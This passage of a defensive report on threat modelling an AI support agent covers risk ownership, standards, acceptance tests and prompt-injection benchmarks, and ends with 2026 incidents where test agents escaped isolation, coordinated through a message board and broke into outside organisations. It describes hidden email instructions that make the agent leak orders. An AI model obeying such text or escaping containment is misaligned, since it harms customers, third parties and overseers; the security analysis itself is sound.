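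When several threats are merged into one row, a team might close the row once the shared control passes its tests, even though one of the original threats could still succeed by another route. The merged row should therefore list the threats it replaced, and the tests should cover each of them. MAESTRO also merges duplicates, but it keeps threats and mitigations on separate, linked cards, so a team can apply one mitigation to several threats without copying its details. This works well in software that maintains the links but is tedious in a spreadsheet.

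A severity cut-off is quicker. The team could show managers only the threats rated high, much as MAESTRO's executive summary lists the top three risks. But the cut-off should apply to impact alone, or it could hide the threat of a customer being injured by a damaged lamp. It should also come late in the process because, as OWASP points out, a team can't pick the most important threats before it has found them. Even then, people who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to rate a threat just below the cut-off, so someone should occasionally read the rows that managers don't see.

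The team could also keep the rows in its issue tracker. Engineers already check it every day, and it handles names, due dates and statuses better than a separate document. It is less suitable for decisions that involve no work, such as accepting a threat. A ticket for a mitigation also normally closes when the code is finished, even though the residual risk and the review trigger remain.

The shop would probably do best with a one-page index, a card for each threat and a ticket for each mitigation. The index would list each threat's identifier, one-sentence description, severity, risk owner and status, with the highest impact first. Ana Ruiz could read it in a few minutes, while Jonas Weber would normally need only his ticket and the card it links to. NIST divides the information in much the same way, between a short register and a detail record, and W3C recommends an index of numbered threats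 with the details elsewhere.

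## Who owns a threat, and who may accept the risk that remains?

In the shop's register, Ana Ruiz is the risk owner for the hidden email (SHOP-04), and Jonas Weber and Lena Fischer are the action owners. The shop also has to decide who may approve the agent's launch while some risk remains. In a small company this could be the risk owner, but approving the launch is a separate power, and the team should record who holds it.

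### Risk owner, action owner and the person who accepts

The risk management standard ISO 31000, as quoted by the training company Simplilearn, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". NIST makes the risk owner responsible for keeping a risk within the organisation's requirements. A separate risk manager may manage the chosen response, and NIST also suggests recording an action owner for each specific activity.

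ISO and NIST give different people the authority to accept risk. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, an organisation must get its risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a vendor's guide, reproduces the clause.

US federal agencies use an "authorizing official". NIST's glossary entry *AO* defines this person as a senior official with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk, a decision that covers the whole system.

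A company needs both kinds of acceptance because risks add up. Suppose ten risk owners each accept a threat with a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each owner's decision may be defensible, but somebody has to decide whether the company can accept the total risk.

| Role | Responsibility | At the shop |
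|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Decides whether to reduce or accept one threat | Ana Ruiz, head of customer service |
| Action owner | Builds or operates one mitigation | Jonas Weber for the ownership check, Lena Fischer for the reply address |
| Person who accepts risk for the system | Decides whether the agent may launch with everything that remains | Marta Keller, managing director (also invented) |

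Keller should also set a limit on what Ruiz can accept alone. NIST gives senior leaders the job of setting an organisation's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. Keller might let Ruiz accept risks that expose one customer at a time, but decide herself whether to accept any that could expose the whole order database. Ruiz could then accept the residual risk in SHOP-04, because someone who breaks into a customer's mailbox can obtain only that customer's orders.

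### Why a team name isn't enough

ISO's "person or entity" and NIST's "designated party" could each be a team, but NIST advises organisations to record the names of the people in each role because this helps them communicate and make decisions in time. The software company GitLab is stricter. The *Threat Modeling HowTo* in its public handbook tells staff to create follow-up issues (entries in a task tracker) with "directly responsible individuals and due dates".

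GitLab's rule of naming one person as the owner is better for a threat register. If a row's owner is "platform team", a manager who needs a decision by Friday doesn't know whom to ask, and each engineer can leave the work to a colleague. The team is still worth recording as a second contact.

The person who builds a feature shouldn't be the only one to accept its risk. Weber knows the order look-up better than anyone, so the shop should rely on his account of what the ownership check can't stop. But he has a deadline to meet, and if the check fails, customers and support staff suffer most of the consequences. He may also overrate his work, just as the students who tested STRIDE didn't realise how many threats they had missed.

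The opposite mistake is for a manager to accept a risk without understanding it. In an old draft, archived by OWASP as *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix D*, NIST noted that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and sometimes make decisions without fully understanding the risks, and it proposed wider oversight across the organisation. A simpler remedy for the shop is to have Weber describe the residual risk by its consequences. Ruiz can judge "someone who breaks into a customer's mailbox can read that customer's orders", but probably not "sender authentication depends on mailbox integrity".

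In a two-person company, the builder may also have to own the risk. The other person should at least read the decision and agree to it before launch.

### Blame and staff turnover

One objection to naming individuals is that it invites blame. Someone who expects punishment for an incident may refuse to own a threat, rate it low enough to escape attention, or demand controls out of proportion to the harm. A company can reduce this problem by judging owners on how they made the decision. If Ruiz read the test results and stayed within her limit, a later attack doesn't show that she acted badly. ISO's definition also helps because it pairs accountability with authority. An owner who can't delay a launch or get any of the engineers' time can be blamed for a threat but can do little about it.

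The other objection, that names go out of date, is true, but the remedy is mostly clerical. SHOP-04 gives Ruiz's job as well as her name, so her successor can find the row. If she leaves before the shop appoints a successor, her rows should pass to Keller. A short script could compare the register with the staff list every week and flag any owner who no longer works there. It wouldn't flag "platform team", even if everyone who understood the threat had left.

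### Dividing up the hidden email

An outsider who uses a hidden instruction to get another customer's order exploits four things, each controlled by a different person. In this example, Weber works on the order-database team and Fischer on the agent program.

| What the attack relies on | Who controls it | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions in an email | The model provider | Train the model to resist them | Tell which orders belong to the sender |
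| The look-up returns any order | The order-database team | Check who owns the order | Control where the reply goes |
| The program sends the reply to the outsider | The agent's engineers | Send order details only to the address on the order | Change the rules of the order database |
| The agent answers questions about orders | Ruiz | Have support staff answer them instead | Build the technical controls |

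Neither engineering team yet owns the task of telling the ownership check which customer the agent is answering. The agent program should take this from the shop's email system. If it lets the model fill in the customer's address instead, a hidden instruction could supply the victim's address along with the victim's order number, and the check would approve the request. Weber's tests could all pass while this flaw remained, because they call the look-up directly. The shop should add a third action to SHOP-04, supplying the sender's identity to the check, and make Fischer its owner.

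Ruiz is a good choice of risk owner even though she can't build any of this. She answers for the service to the customers whose details could leak, and she can withdraw the feature. Microsoft argues in a post on its secure development process that AI risks often start in business processes and user experience design, which its security reviews used to leave to other specialists. Ruiz may know, for instance, that many customers order from one email address and write from another. The ownership check would refuse their requests, and support staff might look for ways around it.

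Ruiz doesn't manage Weber, so she can't make the order-database team put the check first. But she can have her own staff handle order questions until the check passes its tests. If the two teams can't agree on whether the effects of the delay are acceptable, Keller should decide, since Keller has authority over both.

The register shouldn't list the model provider as an owner, because nobody there has agreed to be responsible for the shop's customers. An employee of the shop has to own each assumption about the provider. For example, the owner of the assumption that the provider deletes prompts within 30 days would check the contract and watch for changes to it.

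### What the shop can ask of the model provider

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, divides security work among several kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it into use, and data custodians keep the data accurate and control who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. The model provider is a developer. The shop is a system operator, the custodian of its order records and probably also a developer, since it built the agent around the model.

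The table shows how ETSI divides the work that matters most to the shop. "Should" marks a recommendation, and everything else is a requirement for an organisation that follows the standard.

| Subject | Model provider | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | Tell operators about threats it can't resolve | Include them in its own threat analysis and inform users |
| Testing | Test the model before release; should share the findings | Re-run evaluations of the model and test the agent before launch |
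| Customers' data | Explain how it uses and stores the data | Pass this on to users in an accessible way |
| Model changes | Provide security updates where possible; should help operators assess changes, for example with early access | Tell users before updating the model |
| Access to other systems | No duty for the shop's own systems | Give the agent only the permissions it needs |

The shop can ask for everything in the provider's column but may not get it. EN 304 223 is voluntary, and a small customer probably can't negotiate special terms with a large AI company. The shop can read the provider's standard terms, ask whether the provider follows EN 304 223, and compare the answers with a competitor's. ETSI requires the shop to do this kind of due diligence and recommends that it make sure the provider is following the standard.

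If the shop chooses a poorly documented model, ETSI requires it to be able to justify the choice in writing, for example that there was no other supplier. The shop must also assess the risk, add compensating controls and share the documentation with users.

No contract could make it safe for the shop to rely on the model alone. The provider might promise to keep improving the model's resistance to prompt injection, but no known training method prevents these attacks entirely. Even if the provider agreed to pay for failures, it would pay only after the outsider had read the order. The shop must therefore handle the ownership check, the reply address, the refund limits and the contents of the customer notes itself. It can also reduce the customer data it puts in each prompt without the provider's help.

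### Voluntary standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so its "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to follow the code. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's approach. The government planned to use the code as the basis for an ETSI standard, and promised to update the code to match that standard.

ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and replaced it that December with a full European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists the UK code among the standard's sources, and the code and the standard have almost identical sections on threat modelling. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption doesn't make it law, though a customer could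 make it binding by writing it into a contract.

Both texts require developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. They also require a new analysis of the risks that arise when a setting is added or changed, which would cover a new tool for the shop's agent. They recommend but do not require regular reviews and coverage of attacks specific to AI. Their examples of such attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three concern training or training data, so a team that looked only for those would miss the hidden email, although both texts mention indirect prompt injection in their introductions.

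Neither text requires a named risk owner or a signed acceptance of residual risk. They assign duties to types of organisation, and let system operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls. ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, requires risk owners to accept the residual risks and the organisation to keep records of how it treats them. The shop could sensibly use ETSI's standard to decide what to examine and ISO's rule to decide who signs the acceptance of residual risk.

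### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law, but the articles closest to threat modelling apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires a documented risk management process that continues throughout such a system's life. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable. Ruiz and Keller make their decisions at the same two levels, though Article 9 doesn't specify who in a company must judge whether either risk is acceptable.

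Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late preparation of technical standards in its preamble as one reason for the changes.

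The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, since it answers questions about orders and pays small refunds. Under the amended rules, a system meant only to assist users or make service more efficient also doesn't perform a safety function. The agent's risk classification would change if the shop let it decide which customers could buy on credit. Data protection law applies either way, because the agent handles customers' names, addresses and purchases.

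### How GitLab divides the work

At GitLab, an AI agent writes the first draft of a threat model. An employee describes a new feature, and the agent asks questions about it and produces a data flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data involved. The agent uses PASTA, a threat modelling method that relates attacks to business risks, and sorts threats by STRIDE category. The employee confirms each threat before it goes into the document. A 22-point checklist shows whether anything GitLab requires is missing.

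The feature team then compares the draft with how the feature works, removes false alarms and adds threats the agent missed. When the team is satisfied, it asks the application security team to review the document as a merge request, a proposed change that others examine before it is added to the stored files. GitLab tells employees that the security review doesn't replace their own.

This order makes sense because the feature team is more likely to notice a wrong diagram, while security specialists are more likely to notice a missing attack. But both groups start from the agent's draft and could overlook the same gap. GitLab acknowledges that threats are hard to find with automation alone. It also tells staff to use at least Opus 5, an Anthropic model, because smaller models find noticeably fewer threats. It publishes no figures for any model.

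GitLab wants each threat to have its own issue, with an assignee and a due date or milestone. The project manager is the first assignee, sets the priority and reassigns the issue as appropriate. A security engineer helps the team plan a response and reviews the mitigation before the code is merged, so the builder isn't the only judge of whether it works. Some threats involve other departments. For example, if people could exploit a feature to get free computing time, the team should contact the staff who handle abuse.

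The process covers action owners well but is less clear about risk owners. Once the project manager reassigns an issue to an engineer, the assignee field no longer shows who answers for the threat. Under the guide, teams discuss how to "avoid, prevent, detect, or recover from" each threat, but accepting it isn't listed as an option. The guide also doesn't name anyone who may approve a launch while an issue is open. GitLab may settle this elsewhere, but a company that copied the guide would need to add a rule for who can give that approval.

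GitLab's guide describes what employees should do, so it can't show how often they follow up on what they find. The shop could easily measure its own follow-up. Each month, Ruiz could count the mitigations past their due date and the threats whose risk owner has neither accepted them nor approved a plan. If the same rows kept appearing, she would know that their owners lacked either the time or the authority to deal with them, and could take the list to Keller.

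## When is a mitigation good enough to launch?

Ruiz and Keller need to know what the support agent's tests prove to make a sound decision about it. The shop can write two kinds of acceptance criterion. A property criterion requires a property that software outside the model enforces, such as "the agent's database credential can read only the sender's orders". A rate criterion limits how often the model may misbehave, for example by setting a maximum attack success rate.

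### Properties and rates

To satisfy the property criterion, the agent program would obtain a new credential for each email, tied to the customer who sent it. The database would then return only that customer's orders, regardless of the model's output. An engineer could test this by logging in with a test customer's credential and requesting every order in the database. The credential is stronger than the ownership check in SHOP-04 because it protects every tool that reads the order records, not just one.

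Engineers can test such controls like other software. SHOP-04 requires the look-up to refuse 500 requests for other people's orders. The look-up compares two customers' details using fixed code, so engineers can choose cases likely to expose a mistake, such as cancelled orders or two customers with the same name. If it behaved randomly, 500 refusals would show only that it failed less than about 0.6% of the time. Engineers may still miss a bug, such as a cache that returns the previous customer's result, but once they find and fix it, an attacker can't get round the code by rewording an email.

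A rate is an average over the emails the team tried. It can change when the provider updates the model, and attackers will look for emails the team missed. The mitigation for a severe threat should therefore depend on a property of the system instead of a rate. Similarly, under OpenAI's guide for companies, a policy can enforce a payment limit, but a second model that reviews the agent's actions is only an advisory check and should never be the sole protection against something that must not happen automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions.

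The property has to describe the right condition. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to make a new contract. Similarly, a refund can be within the shop's 100-euro limit without being due.

### Turning "never do" boundaries into tests

Microsoft asks teams to decide early what a system must never do, since some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. It doesn't explain how to test these boundaries. One way is to find the component that would carry out the forbidden action and use ordinary code to block it there.

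| The agent must never | Property to enforce | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Show a customer's order to someone else | The database credential reads only the sender's orders | Request every order with a test customer's credential |
| Pay a refund that staff have refused | The payment code looks for an earlier refusal | Request refused refunds again, in full and in part |
| Let an email change a customer's refund rights | The agent can save only fixed fields in the notes, such as preferred language | Try to save a sentence about refunds |
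| Give advice on damaged electrical goods | The agent can send only replies that staff have written, with order details filled in | Try to send any other text |

The last boundary is the hardest to enforce because code can't reliably recognise unsafe advice. The program could send support staff every email from a customer who has bought a lamp, but it would miss emails from people who received one as a gift. Fixed replies avoid this problem, provided none of them could be mistaken for safety advice, but they make the agent less helpful. Teams can often enforce a "never" only by forbidding more than they wanted to. If the shop won't accept the extra restrictions, it has to measure how often the program fails to pass on emails that should go to staff.

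Microsoft's list of mitigations includes both kinds of control. Least-privilege access and allow lists of permitted sources or destinations enforce properties. Marking an email as untrusted makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, so the team has to measure the effect. Human approval is partly enforceable, since code can guarantee that a person sees a request but not that they make the right decision.

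Microsoft has also tried to make protection from prompt injection a property of the system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically. It labels data by origin and restricts what data from untrusted sources can affect. Like David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges, it would interfere with the shop's refunds if applied strictly.

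### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose a team runs *n* independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The table also shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *k* independent attempts if the true success rate, *p*, were as high as the bound. That chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

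| Clean trials | Upper bound on success rate | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A team that claims an attack success rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials with no successes. One success in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound to 0.16%, and the team would need about 4,700 trials with only one success to support the same claim.

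The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every run. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If the team repeats the whole test up to five times until it passes, that chance rises to 23%. Requiring a clean test can also block good systems. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

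According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. With 129 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, and it applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic also reports large gains in prompt injection resistance over Opus 4.8, so the result is consistent with a real improvement, but it isn't strong enough to justify relying on the model to protect a whole order database.

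### Tests and attacks are rarely independent

Developers often run many attacks in the same environment. Anthropic tested browser agents with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and each published rate came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used every attempt, 2,200 attempts cover only 22 environments. With no successes in 2,200 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.14% if the attempts were independent, but about 14% if attempts in the same environment always had the same outcome. The right figure would be between the two.

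Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's chatbot test has a similar problem. Repeating each prompt three times helps reveal random variation, but the test still includes at most 50 different attacks.

A large collection of attacks can also contain very few ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Forty tasks is a small sample, but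 the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

Repeated attempts on one target are correlated too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be 99%. It is probably lower because some scenarios were easy to break while others resisted almost every attack. The shop can't tell from an average rate which group its own agent belongs to.

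Adaptive attackers also violate the assumption, because they learn from each failure and their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's article also describes PIPETTE, a defence the same researchers built. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it in under 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of attempts on a general test and the second is a share of tasks chosen for their weakness. Still, a team that tested only with ready-made attacks could badly underestimate a persistent attacker.

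A team can reduce these problems by counting scenarios instead of attempts. In each scenario, the attacker has one goal and a fixed number of attempts, and can revise the attack after each failure. The team records whether any attempt succeeds. It also varies the techniques and types of email so that the scenarios have as little in common as possible.

### How often does prompt injection succeed in 2026?

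Developers publish some test results for new models in reports called system cards. VentureBeat summarises the results for Opus 4.6, released in February, and later covered Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its coding and computer use tests of Opus 4.6 were against adaptive attackers.

Public evaluators offer a check on developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from contests and from benchmarks that reuse the contests' attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results from July, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes later results.

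| Model and test | Attempts | Were the attacks adapted? | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Yes | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | Yes | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | Yes | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Yes | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | In earlier contests | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
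| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | In earlier contests | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | In earlier contests | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | In earlier contests | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | In earlier contests | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| 24 models, November contest | 1 | Yes, by participants | 0.3% to 11.4% | Gray Swan |

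How likely an attack is to succeed depends on both the model and the task. On the same benchmark, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack but usually failed within 200 attempts when operating a computer.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable when the tests differ. Opus 4.8 looks much weaker than Opus 4.6 in the coding results, but the cause could be a harder test. The small gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon may also mean nothing, since Gray Swan's injection benchmark now has a version 2.0 and the two models may have been tested on different versions. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason it trained an automated attacker.

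The November contest mixed prompt injections with jailbreaks, and participants made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model, so the overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt combines skilled attackers with many people who never succeeded. The shop has more reason to worry about the skilled attackers.

A score is of little use for a launch decision without the test conditions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for that model, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. Whether that is good depends on how many attempts attackers had and whether they could adapt. OpenAI calls another model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps a customer choose between the two, but the shop can't compare it with a threshold.

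Tests that resemble office work can produce far worse results than general benchmarks. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed most of them. Their employer, Alice, is an AI safety vendor and benefits from alarming results, but a low failure rate on a general benchmark still doesn't guarantee a low rate in a particular company.

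Longer conversations may also be riskier. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 3.6% of the time with a single message and 16.2% with several. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. Many of these attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to hidden instructions in an email. But the shop's customers can reply as often as they like, so its tests should include whole email threads.

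### Criteria for the hidden email

The shop can now expand the acceptance criteria in SHOP-04, and the existing test of the reply address stays in place. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Test and sample size | Threshold | Version to record | Decision if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order access (property) | Request every order with each of 20 test customers' credentials | Each credential returns all of that customer's orders and no others | Agent build and database access rules | Launch without the order look-up |
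| Sender's identity (property) | Send 100 emails that forge another customer's address or claim that customer's identity in the text | The program treats none of them as coming from the other customer | Agent build and email settings | Launch without the order look-up |
| Resistance to hidden instructions (rate) | Give an adaptive attacker 15 attempts in each of 300 scenarios | The model's output asks for another customer's order in at most eight scenarios | Model, system prompt, email filter and attack set | Delay the launch, improve the defences and retest with new attacks |
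| Usefulness (rate) | Send 200 genuine questions, half with hidden instructions added | Staff judge at least 180 replies correct | Same as for resistance | Adjust the filter, then repeat both rate tests |

Eight successful attacks in 300 scenarios give a 95% upper bound of just under 5% on the true success rate. An agent with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would almost certainly fail. These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent. If the team built them by combining 30 techniques with ten types of email, the results would be correlated, so it should add a rule that no technique may succeed with more than two of its ten emails. That rule would catch a technique that often works even when the overall success rate is low.

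The usefulness test, like the 100 legitimate requests already in SHOP-04, catches a defence that blocks everything. In one test reported by Help Net Security, the detection tool PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

The team needs to retest with attacks that nobody used to improve the filter. Gray Swan similarly keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. The shop should also rerun the rate tests when the provider changes the model, since the old result came from a different system.

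Thresholds should be larger than the variation expected by chance. Cisco recommends holding a release if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points, according to SC Media. Its study used 1,456 multi-message conversations for 15 models, an average of about 97 per model. With samples that small and a success rate of around 16%, chance would often move the result by three or four points. Cisco's rule would need much larger samples to distinguish real deterioration from chance.

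A flaw that fails the order-access test could expose the whole order database, so only Keller could approve a launch that left the look-up in place. Weber and Fischer shouldn't lower a threshold after seeing the results, because whatever they had built would then pass.

### Does a threshold approve known failures?

A rule that allows eight successful attacks in 300 scenarios can be stronger than one that allows none in a smaller test. If a team ran 20 scenarios and no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Eight successes in 300 scenarios are better evidence of a low rate. A critic could object that the shop is agreeing to release an agent it knows will fail, but any finite test leaves some possible failure rate, and setting a threshold makes the team state how much it will tolerate.

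The team should also try to fix each of the eight failures. The threshold mainly helps the team decide whether to launch despite the failures nobody has found. Blocking those eight emails might do little to stop reworded versions, which is another reason to retest with new attacks.

The objection is convincing when each failure causes severe harm. A 1% limit on disclosing strangers' orders would be unacceptable because an attacker could keep sending emails. Under the shop's criteria, however, a "success" means that the model's output contained a request for the wrong order, which the database credential would then block. OpenAI also distinguishes an attempted action from completed impact.

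### When to remove the feature

Sometimes nothing outside the model can prevent a severe harm. Microsoft says that if a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, it should rethink the feature instead of accepting the risk by default. The case for removing the feature is strongest when the harm is irreversible and attackers can retry with little effort. A low measured attack success rate doesn't justify launching in that situation, because the people who would be harmed haven't agreed to the risk.

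The shop would face this choice if it couldn't reliably identify who had sent an email. Neither the ownership check nor the database credential would protect customers. The team could remove order details from replies and send a link to the shop's account page, where customers must log in. The agent could still answer questions about delivery times and returns. Customers would have to take an extra step, but a hidden instruction could no longer make the agent reveal an order, because the agent couldn't read orders.

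Refunds are harder to decide. TechRepublic recommends mandatory human approval for all payments, which would end the agent's automatic refunds of up to 100 euros. The shop could reasonably keep them if the payment code enforces a daily cap and checks for earlier refusals, because the shop would then risk only a known amount of its own money each day. If the engineers can't enforce the cap before launch, the agent should prepare refunds for staff to approve until the cap is in place.

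## What have incidents shown threat models to leave out, and when must they be revised?

The shop's threat model describes the agent on the day it launches. Changes to the product can make it wrong, and some of its assumptions may never have been true. In summer 2026, several AI developers reported that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Their reports don't include threat models for the test environments, but they describe what the developers relied on to contain the agents.

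### How OpenAI's isolation failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it depended on an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents in the Hugging Face breach had no direct internet access. They got software packages from an internal service, which OpenAI ran using another company's product.

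From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was responsible for the isolation because it ran both the environment and the package service.

On a data flow diagram, the agents' route to the internet would appear as two arrows, one between the agents and the package service and one between the service and the internet. An analyst who checked one element at a time could easily approve both without noticing that they formed a path.

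OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they say were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

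Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. The unsolved tasks seem to have led agents to look for a way out, a risk that a threat model might miss if it treats test questions as harmless inputs.

OpenAI had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and OpenAI later established that it was agents. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the credentials that agents had shared, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July,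 but agents were reaching the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The timeline suggests that OpenAI fixed individual flaws without reconsidering whether the package service was a safe boundary. Incident response leaders didn't understand at the time why the message board mattered.

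OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it has expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also plans to specify who may stop a test and who may approve its restart. The report's "Changes made" list includes some tools that OpenAI is still developing, so a threat register should mark them as planned.

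### One evaluator and several developers

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises meant to target fictional companies. In the second incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

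Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either company knowing.

In Anthropic's case, unlike OpenAI's, agents had no boundary to break through. Anyone could have discovered the mistake by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. Anthropic was relying on a supplier's work, as a team does with a consumed asset, but this part of it was easy to check.

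Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had a similar incident. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that, by 7 August, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Developers who use the same supplier can therefore all rely on the same false assumption.

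The companies describe responsibility differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in its environments. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asks for federal testing standards. A developer can avoid some confusion over responsibility by naming one of its own employees to check the supplier's isolation before each test.

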